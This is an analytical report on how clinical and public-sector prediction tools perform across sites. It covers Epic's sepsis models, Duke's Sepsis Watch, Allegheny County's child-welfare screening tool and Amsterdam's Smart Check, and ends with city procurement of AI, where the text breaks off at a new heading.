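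University of Michigan researchers found a much lower AUROC, 0.63, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

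Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

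Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. Dutta and colleagues cite a later Michigan study in which the AUROC was 0.62 overall but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted just the scores from before treatment began. A model that mostly confirms what a doctor already suspects can get decent results in a study but be of little use on a ward.

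Definitions can't explain all of the variation, because accuracy also varied within a single study. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The team suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. In the hospital-by-hospital figures that Patel and colleagues obtained, the two lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56) came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest (both 0.72) from hospitals with rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. But a higher sepsis rate didn't always go with a lower AUROC. One hospital with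 a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, while another with 8.2% had 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of their differences lowered the model's accuracy.

Patel and colleagues combined these results with two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval was 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 sites came from Lyons's study, so the estimate can't be taken as an average for American hospitals. The sites also differ so much that an average is little help to a buyer.

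Some of Epic's other models kept more of their accuracy. Its deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care or die, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own. The readmission model fell from 0.73 to 0.70. But a model for planning end-of-life care fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and one that predicts missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Some outside tests covered narrow groups, such as cancer patients or people with HIV, so those comparisons may be unfair to Epic. Still, one Epic model's good results don't guarantee that another will do well. The deterioration index's results also varied, from 0.63 among COVID-19 patients at one site to 0.85 at another.

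### The second version and local tuning

Epic released version 2 in 2022 and let hospitals localise it. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients, using 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned version 2 beforehand. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

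That is a large improvement, but we can't attribute all of it to local tuning. Epic also replaced the original regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. It revised the predictors and trained the new model on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues then judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which favoured version 2 because Epic had trained it on that definition. They note that they can't say how version 2 would have performed without tuning.

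*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 at Tufts, another Boston-area health system. With no local tuning, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalisations. This is in the middle of the range for the four tuned systems, so the new design may have produced much of the gain by itself.

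Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.86 is for whole hospitalisations. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. But a nurse sees scores one at a time and wants to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. When the team tested scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they counted by hospitalisation.

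Tuning may make more difference here. At Mass General Brigham, where the hospital system had trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores, also looking eight hours ahead. That is well above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found, but the patients were different, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour of a stay, which could by itself produce a lower figure. None of these teams ran tuned and untuned copies on the same patients, so it is reasonable to think that localisation helps, but not yet possible to say by how much.

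Large differences between the four health systems also remained after tuning. Wong and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
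| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for first trials of version 2. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and a larger share at Emory. Michigan could not have borrowed a threshold from a hospital that seemed similar, either. The Michigan and Oregon sites were both large academic hospitals that treat complicated cases, but an alert in Oregon was twice as likely to be right as one in Michigan.

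Part of the variation came from the speed of blood tests. Version 2 doesn't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded from the accuracy figures anyone who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no result. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. A nurse or laboratory manager could have told a buyer how long blood results usually take, without knowing anything about decision trees.

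### Who counts as having sepsis?

Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores from 198,494 encounters against three established definitions of sepsis. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not have influenced the results.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
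| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A vendor could honestly advertise any of these AUROCs, but the highest one doesn't come with the most accurate alerts. At the reported thresholds, about 11% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and about 7% under SEP-1, partly because SEP-1 classifies fewer than half as many patients as septic.

The right definition of sepsis depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to improve its federal quality reports has reason to use SEP-1, while one that wants to treat infections earlier may prefer another. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, also requires that a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a model that raised no alert would be scored as correct.

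### Should a model have to work everywhere?

Medical journals often ask researchers to show that a new model works at other hospitals. Futoma and colleagues think this is a mistake. If an infection model prevents outbreaks at hospital A, its failure at hospital B is no reason for hospital A to stop using it. They argue that the demand for universal models often produces software that performs poorly or only passably at many sites instead of well at one. They also observe that vendors benefit financially from a product that seems to suit everyone, because they can spread its development costs over many hospitals.

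They allow that general models may be feasible where the signal is strong and local variation is small, as in some medical imaging, and that they are desirable when researchers want to understand a disease. Hospitals can share their methods in any case. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, similarly proposes sharing the recipe for a model and letting each hospital build one with its own data.

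Shah also co-wrote *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) with Youssef, Pencina and colleagues. External validation means testing a model on people from outside the data used to build it, often at another hospital. The paper argues that researchers tend to choose the other hospital because its data are available, and that success there reveals little about how the model will do at a third. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the paper argues, one would have to ask how that was possible. It recommends local validation, in which hospitals measure a system's performance on their own cases before they start using it and at intervals afterwards. It also argues that Epic implicitly accepted this approach when it decided to tune its sepsis model for each hospital.

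*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares predictions for intensive care patients across hospitals. Simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. Simpler models also transferred better between hospitals, so a developer who has to serve many sites can reduce the drop in performance by keeping the model simple.

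Other researchers still want tests at several sites. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place that developed it, while accepting that no tool is ever "fully validated". Buyers have largely practical reasons to want outside tests. Results from ten other hospitals can rule out a bad product before anyone spends money on a local trial, and a small agency may have too few cases to test a system alone. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases with the rarer outcome. A county that takes 300 hotline calls a year, 10% of which end in removal, would need more than three years of records to reach 100, and its staff, forms or policies might well have changed in that time.

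Local validation can miss errors because it only compares a model's predictions with local records. Futoma and colleagues mention a case in which patients with both pneumonia and asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors had treated them more intensively. A model that scored them as low-risk would pass a test against those records. If staff then used the score to decide who needed intensive care, they might withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive. Retraining on local data would not correct the error, because the error came from those data. An expert could spot it by asking why asthma appeared to protect people.

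The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model at many sites and then locally before use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the tests a model needs should depend on where people will use it and what could go wrong. A model for one hospital needs a good local test, while one sold nationally also needs tests across institutions. For an agency buying such a product, the Epic studies suggest that outside results are useful for choosing what to try but can't replace a local test, since the Michigan hospital could not have learned from a published average to use a threshold of 14.

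### Large language models

Large language models read ordinary text, so two hospitals don't need to use the same codes or forms, and their developers train them on writing from a vast range of sources. They still seem to need local testing, because the evidence from 2026 suggests that they cope well with some local differences but not all.

*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (Bhatt, Warner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could tell if a note described a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery. The 1,412 notes came from three Connecticut hospitals that belonged to the same health system but wrote their notes quite differently. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from Meta, was correct about 97%, 100% and 96% of the time at the three hospitals, with no local training. Meditron-7B, a much smaller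 model with extra medical training, was correct about 60%, 21% and 39% of the time.

Much of the variation in Meditron's figures probably comes from how common the procedure was at each hospital, although it looks like a failure to understand local writing styles. Meditron classified about nine notes in ten as describing the procedure, so it would seem more accurate wherever the procedure was more common. Llama's results are better evidence that a capable model can handle different styles. Deciding whether a procedure met the criteria for a complex one was harder. Llama was still the most accurate of the three models at each hospital, but the researchers found significant differences between sites. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

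Results on other tasks are mixed. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) reports excellent AUROCs across research sites, from 0.926 to 0.991. Accuracy varied more, from 78% to 90%, which the researchers attributed to differences in the participants each site had included. A model can rank children well at every site and still have twice the error rate at one as at another if the threshold doesn't suit both.

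*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that was trained at one site to write reports on recordings of brain activity, then tested at another. Its reports overlapped 36% less with the wording of doctors' reports than those of a model trained at the second site, but scored only 8% lower on a measure of similarity in meaning. The model had kept much of the content but missed the local reporting conventions. A specialist might not mind an unfamiliar layout, but an office that extracts information from fixed headings could lose some of it.

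The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* also found that models performed better on their developers' own data than on outside data. None of the studies it covered had tested a model's output in ordinary clinical work, where staff would have to decide what to do with it.

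## What happens when a system is developed with its users?

A hospital can learn from a test on local records whether a model suits its patients, but not whether anyone will act on the alerts. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and the city of Amsterdam each developed its own decision system and consulted people while developing it. Duke and Allegheny put theirs into regular use, while Amsterdam dropped its system after a pilot.

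### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In October 2015, frontline clinicians at Duke proposed a project to catch sepsis earlier. The hospital had already tried automatic warnings, but they wore staff out with false alarms and did not improve patients' outcomes. According to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, managers then put together a team of data scientists, statisticians, emergency and intensive care doctors, and nurses, who spent a long time collecting requirements from staff before anyone wrote code. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, also list interface designers and regulatory advisers on the team, but no patients.

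The clinicians first had to choose a definition of sepsis. They adopted criteria close to SEP-1, the federal quality measure, that a computer could check while the patient was still in the hospital. Under Duke's definition, a patient has sepsis when three things occur together: at least two signs of inflammation, such as a heart rate above 90 or a fever; an order for a blood culture; and a sign of organ damage, such as low blood pressure. When the team applied this definition to past admissions, 68% of sepsis cases began within 24 hours of arrival in the emergency department, so they started in that department.

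Staff also decided who should get the alerts. Emergency doctors were tired of alarms, so the clinicians chose the rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse watches a list of emergency patients on a tablet, reads the chart of anyone at high risk and phones the doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse checks that each step of the treatment happens on time.

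The designers had planned a simple display of sepsis risk scores. After repeated meetings with the nurses, they turned it into a tool for tracking patients through treatment and removed a feature that could hide a patient from the list for 12 hours. Clinical leaders accepted a model that couldn't explain its scores because they wanted a high positive predictive value. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but is treated in much the same way whatever the cause.

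Sepsis Watch ran silently on live data for three months before launch. The team set the risk threshold so that a single nurse would receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour, and clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases. Nurses began using the system on 5 November 2018. On an average day, about 14 patients met the definition of sepsis and about seven were at high risk of it.

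A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators had to approve any later changes. Before one of the first changes, the rapid response nurses rang a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurse. They now ring the bedside nurse directly.

### The work of making it fit

All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Much of it had little to do with software. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency doctors, two groups that had rarely dealt with each other.

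The nurses did more of this work after launch. Elish and Watkins call it "repair" in *Repairing Innovation* because the new tool had broken some of the hospital's routines. Nurses now phoned doctors, often strangers, to suggest a diagnosis. When doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Nurses learned to begin a call with a detail from the patient's chart to show that they had read it.

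For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after launch. The nurses thought the model was accurate and better than the tools they had used before. The doctors said it had made them more alert to sepsis, but they trusted it less than the nurses did, and some resented the calls. One described each call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Several thought it would be more useful to trainees, or in hospitals that saw less sepsis than theirs.

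Three of the eight nurses had helped design the system, but only one of the seven doctors had. Taking part may have made the nurses more favourable towards it. But they had also seen weekly reports of the programme's success, and they made the calls that interrupted the doctors.

One doctor complained that they would have bet money on getting a call from Sepsis Watch within an hour of ordering any blood culture. This points to a problem in the design. The definition of sepsis makes such calls likely, because a patient can't meet it until someone orders a culture, and by then the doctor already suspects an infection. The model's inputs also include treatments such as antibiotics, which the developers kept because they improved its predictions. The first version of the model Epic sells had much the same weakness. Sepsis Watch had it even though clinicians at Duke had helped write the definition.

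### Did Duke's patients do better?

Duke measured success mainly by the treatment bundle, the set of tests and treatments that federal regulators expect hospitals to complete within three and six hours. Will Ratliff, who managed the rollout, presented early results at a conference in 2019, and Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reported them. *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a 2023 case study by the health technology association HIMSS, gives later figures.

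| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Data Management | Patients who received the whole bundle | 28% | 63% |
| HIMSS | Bundle compliance at Duke University Hospital | 31% | 68% |
| Sendak and colleagues | Patients who received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours | 51% | No figure given |

The first two rows suggest that compliance more than doubled. The third row's starting point should be higher because it covers only part of the bundle. But it also covers only the six months before launch, while the 28% is an average going back to 2016. If care was already improving by 2018, the long average makes the later gain look bigger than it was.

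It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model's predictions. Duke retrained its nurses on sepsis, sent out weekly reports and assigned one nurse on each shift to follow up on unfinished treatments. Before the project, clinical leaders had found that patients often received some items in the bundle but not the follow-up steps. A nurse with a list of unfinished treatments could have fixed much of that without predictions of who would develop sepsis.

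HIMSS also reports that deaths among sepsis patients at Duke's three hospitals fell by 31%, from 8% to 5.5%. That would be a large benefit, but the case study gives no dates, patient numbers or comparison group, and it promotes the association's own rating scheme for hospital records. Its figures for the old warning system are also inconsistent. In one place 63% of alerts are false, and in another there are more than 5.5 false alerts for each true one, which would be about 85%.

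Better compliance with the federal sepsis bundle does not show that fewer patients die. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, the evidence that the bundle saves lives is limited, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America has urged regulators to retire the measure. Duke registered an evaluation that compares patients before and after the tool's launch, with bundle compliance as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists that study as completed. The team considered assigning patients at random, but worried that nurses and doctors trained on the tool would also change how they treated the comparison group.

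Sepsis Watch later performed well on data from hospitals far from the one where it was developed. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. This is some evidence that a model built for one hospital can work at another, although the researchers judged it by Duke's definition of sepsis, which the Ohio hospitals might not have chosen.

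The Ohio departments would still have needed different thresholds. With the threshold set so that 20% of alerts were right, the model caught 76%, 71% and 61% of cases at three departments but only 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUROC.

Three of the researchers on the Ohio study worked for Cohere Med, a company that had licensed the model from Duke. *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning* (2020) discloses that four of Duke's developers are named inventors of the model but hold no shares in the company. An Ohio hospital that adopted Sepsis Watch would be buying a finished product, with a definition of sepsis, a threshold and a system of phone calls that nurses and doctors elsewhere had worked out.

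### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The hypothetical county hotline resembles a real one in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county published an open request for proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The county held public meetings and commissioned an ethics review from two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the plan acceptable. The request had already asked for predictive analytics, so people at the meetings had a better chance of influencing how the county used a score than whether it used one. As one safeguard, the county withheld the score from the investigators who visit families so that it would not bias their findings.

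Screeners began using the tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked. For each child on a call, one model estimated the chance that the child would later be placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further call to the hotline. The software converted both estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

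Some time after launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for facts about a family, which made some scores wrong. Most were close to correct, but a few were far off. The county disclosed the error, so the researchers could recalculate the scores and see what screeners had done when shown wrong ones, an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

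The researchers first checked whether screeners were using the tool. Screeners still sent about 45% of calls for investigation, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before launch to 71% after it.

But screeners did not rely on the score alone. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. A call that should have been labelled mandatory was as likely to be investigated as one correctly labelled, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the visits tended to support these decisions. In the 11-to-15 group, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed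 scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the families with a mistaken label may have needed an investigation for reasons the caller gave.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners could correct errors because they still had the county's records, which showed the family history that the software had missed. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might do worse. These advantages may be why the hotline did better than the American doctors who barely corrected the cost-based health score. But screeners worked around individual errors and apparently didn't realise that the software was faulty. The researchers suggest that showing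 the facts behind each score on screen might have helped screeners notice the fault, or might have led them to trust those facts and stop checking the records.

The study provides limited evidence that the tool helped children. After launch, 21% of investigations led to new services, up from 18%, which suggests that the county got better at choosing which families to visit. But county staff decide whether to offer services, so this rate does not measure how much harm was prevented. The researchers also worked with the county, which supplied the data.

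### Race, poverty and disability in Allegheny County

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool overstates the danger in poor families because it draws on records of public services. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among calls whose correctly calculated score was in the mandatory range, screeners were no more likely to investigate families from poorer neighbourhoods. This finding doesn't test Eubanks's claim, because screeners may apply the score evenly to rich and poor even if it is too high for the poor.

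The evidence on race also differs between the score and the decision. After launch, the share of calls investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with screeners deciding, and would have been 20 with the tool alone. The county replied that a tool acting alone was hypothetical, since screeners could always override it. That describes the county's practice fairly, but it means the smaller gap depends on screeners continuing to disagree with the score.

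Concerns about disability came up later. The tool used records of mental health and addiction treatment, and the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether this discriminated against disabled parents. The county said that such records could help predict what would happen to a child, and that it had removed some of them as it updated the tool. A parent may reasonably think it unfair for treatment to raise a score, even if the records improve the tool's predictions on average.

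### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of trouble. Its Smart Check system was meant to help welfare staff decide which benefit applications to investigate. The system's entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits and their advocates. The council opposed the project, mainly because its members feared discrimination, but the city carried on.

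When tests on past cases showed that the model was biased, the developers revised it. To test for this sort of bias, developers compare how often the system flags people in each group who have done nothing wrong. If it wrongly flags 30 in 100 migrants and 20 in 100 people born in the Netherlands, for example, developers can give some past cases more weight in training to bring the two rates closer.

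In 2023 the city tried the revised model on roughly 1,600 real applications. Some bias remained, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The groups it wrongly flagged more often now included Dutch nationals, whereas the first version had been biased against migrants. City officials concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective, according to *MIT Technology Review*, and abandoned it.

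A correction that balances the error rates on old cases may not balance them on new ones, because the people who apply can change and the old cases include only those whom staff had chosen to investigate. Balancing is also harder because some groups contain few cases once officials divide 1,600 applications by sex and nationality and count only the people wrongly flagged. Amsterdam could at least examine these problems in public. It gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored applicants, which few vendors would do.

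Developing Smart Check collaboratively was useful, even though the city spent a great deal of time and money and got no working system. The pilot showed that the system was still biased. Without it, the city might have used the system on every applicant, believing that the earlier tests had fixed the problem.

### Who could have stopped these projects?

Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check, but the project continued and ended only after the pilot results came in. The council could give advice, but city officials decided whether to follow it. Its members objected to the idea of scoring applicants for suspicion as well as to the model's errors, so a better-balanced model would not have satisfied them. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have introduced Smart Check despite the council's objections.

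Duke's nurses had much more influence. They sat on the committee that approved changes, and the system could not work without them because its alerts had no effect unless a nurse phoned them through. Screeners in Allegheny County had some of the same power, since they could disagree with a score and, with a supervisor's approval, leave even a mandatory call uninvestigated. Families reported to the hotline and welfare applicants in Amsterdam had no such power. A system can score people without their cooperation, so they depend on formal rights in a way that staff do not.

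It also matters when users are consulted. Duke began with a problem that clinicians had raised and asked staff what they needed before choosing the software, so a suggestion to send the alerts to someone else was still useful. Allegheny County had already asked for predictive analytics by the time it held its meetings. A parent could say that the money should be spent on more caseworkers, but no one would decide that at the meetings.

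An agency that wants consultation to count should decide in advance who can halt the project and on what grounds. Otherwise, a manager who has worked on a system for three years can always find a reason to try another version. Before its trial, the hypothetical county might commit in writing to stopping if the score wrongly flags one group of families much more often than another, or if screeners choose just as well without it. It could also show the results to a panel that includes parents, and require the county's elected officials to justify publicly any decision to overrule the panel.

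### Is there proof that collaboration gives better results?

There is good evidence that users can improve particular parts of a system. Nurses at Duke made the alerts easier to act on, and screeners in Allegheny County caught some errors that would have affected families if the system had been fully automatic. It is much harder to show that a system developed with its users performs better overall than one bought off the shelf.

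A fair test would assign some hospitals or counties at random to develop a system with their staff and others to buy one, then compare what happened to patients or children. None of the three projects did anything like this. Comparing them with agencies that bought software, such as Illinois with its child-protection tool, can't replace such a test, because the agencies also differ in staff, budgets and populations.

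Accuracy figures also don't show whether developing a system with its users works better than buying one. Sepsis Watch performed about as well in Ohio as the locally tuned version of Epic's commercial model did at another health system in the state, but the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Most accounts of successful projects also come from the people who ran them. Duke's developers wrote the main description of Sepsis Watch and took part in the Ohio test, although the anthropologist who studied the nurses had independent funding. Researchers at Johns Hopkins reported that a sepsis system had cut hospital deaths from the condition by 18%, and one of them, Suchi Saria, had founded the company that sells it. Duke's Mark Sendak praised that work in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, but hoped for standardised trials guided by outside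 partners with no stake in the results.

Pooling the existing studies would not help much. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of prediction models in clinical use, covers research published up to May 2025, but the reviewers could not combine the studies because they differed too much in design, setting and outcome. Projects that collapse early are also less likely to produce a paper, so Amsterdam's decision to open its records is unusually useful.

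Sendak and colleagues warn that hospitals without Duke's in-house skills may face higher costs. Duke had a medical school, a statistics department and its own innovation institute. A small county that held meetings like Duke's but had nobody to change the software would get a long list of requests it couldn't carry out.

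## Who makes the choices when a finished product is bought?

Duke's nurses and Allegheny County's screeners worked with developers who could still change the software. When a county buys a finished tool for scoring hotline calls, the vendor has already designed it, and the county can only choose a product, negotiate the contract and decide how staff will use the scores. The county's general purchasing rules largely determine whether screeners or social workers have a say in even those decisions.

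Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 to see how such rules work for AI. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. None was a vendor, a resident or a frontline caseworker, so the study describes procurement from the perspective of the people who run it. The names below are the study's pseudonyms.

### Six steps of a formal purchase

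A formal purchase in these cities usually followed six steps, although some did not need a council vote. The table applies the steps to the hypothetical county. Its last column lists suggestions for where local experts could take part, not what the seven cities did.

| Step | What happens | What local experts could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An employee identifies a use for the software | Screeners and social workers discuss whether a score would help, and what it should predict |
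| Solicitation | The county publishes its requirements and invites proposals | Regional experts add questions about the families in the training data and the laws that apply |
| Review and award | Employees score the proposals and pick a winner | Screeners try each product on closed calls |
| Contract negotiation | The county and the vendor agree on price, length and duties | Staff list the test results and changes they will need later |
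| Council vote (some cities) | Elected members accept or reject the contract | Families and their advocates can object in public |
| Deployment | Staff start using the product | Screeners report errors and alerts they can't act on |

Advice is most useful in the early steps, as it was at Duke. Once the county has signed a contract for a product that predicts removal, a social worker can no longer change which products the county considers.

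To solicit vendors, a city usually issues a request for proposals that sets out what it needs, and vendors reply in detail. Liz, a procurement specialist, showed the researchers how her city had judged the replies for one IT purchase. Ten employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. A caseworker could have been one of the ten, but a score sheet like that has no obvious place to note that the product predicts the wrong thing.

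Other common criteria were cost, security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's existing software. Reviewers seldom asked whether a model's predictions were valid or would hold for local people, because reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. Vendors rarely volunteered this information, and their sales demonstrations shaped what staff believed about the products. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give wrong answers, a risk that was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

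Even cities that asked vendors good questions had trouble judging the answers. Jennifer, a privacy specialist, said her department asked vendors for R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, but did not know what value would be acceptable. A statistician could have explained the figure, but deciding how many mistakes are tolerable also requires someone who knows the work.

Cities had to sign a contract before they could properly try a product, because vendors kept their systems behind a paywall. Three employees regretted terms they had negotiated before the harms came to light. Another city, struggling to reach a vendor, discovered that its contract entitled it to only five phone calls for support. An earlier version of the study, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), reports that some cities used short contracts or formal requests for information to try products before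 committing.

### Purchases that skip the steps

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities mostly acquire AI without a formal solicitation. They interviewed employees rather than counting purchases, but those employees described several easy ways to avoid a solicitation.

The simplest way to buy software is with a purchasing card, a government credit card that employees can use for anything below a set price. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* quotes one employee as saying, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards." Olivia, a procurement director, said that spending limits "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. That works reasonably well for furniture but badly for software that can affect thousands of people at almost no cost. One city piloted a generative AI tool for $5. An employee who buys this way normally accepts the vendor's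 standard terms, and the IT department may not find out until later.

Even the spending limit may not apply to free tools. Adrian, an IT director, recalled an employee who used a free transcription service that collected data without proper consent. The city risked giving the vendor information about residents and confidential government business.

Donations can have the same effect on a larger scale. In 2018, the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had given the city the software for free, so the gift did not trigger the usual city council debate and vote, and council members did not know that the partnership existed.

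Cities also copy contracts that other governments have negotiated, a practice called piggybacking. This saves months of work, and a state can often get a lower price than a city could. But the city usually takes the terms as they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that such arrangements concentrate risk by tying many jurisdictions to the same terms. If our county copied its state's contract for a hotline score, its screeners would have had no part in the planning, solicitation or negotiation behind it.

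A city can acquire AI without buying anything new, because vendors add AI features to software already under contract. Several employees said vendors had refused to let them turn these features off or had refused to stop using city data to train models. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but it is harder to drop software that a whole office depends on. Johnson and colleagues point out that new features can also arrive without notice. This helps explain why one employee thought their city had never bought any AI when colleagues knew that it had.

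Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, run by IT specialists, that could also cover cheap and free products. Hana, an IT analyst, said her city had built its review into its online purchasing system, so she was fairly confident of catching most AI. Such reviews address purchases that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't by themselves bring in anyone who knows about child protection or policing.

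### What vendors would not disclose

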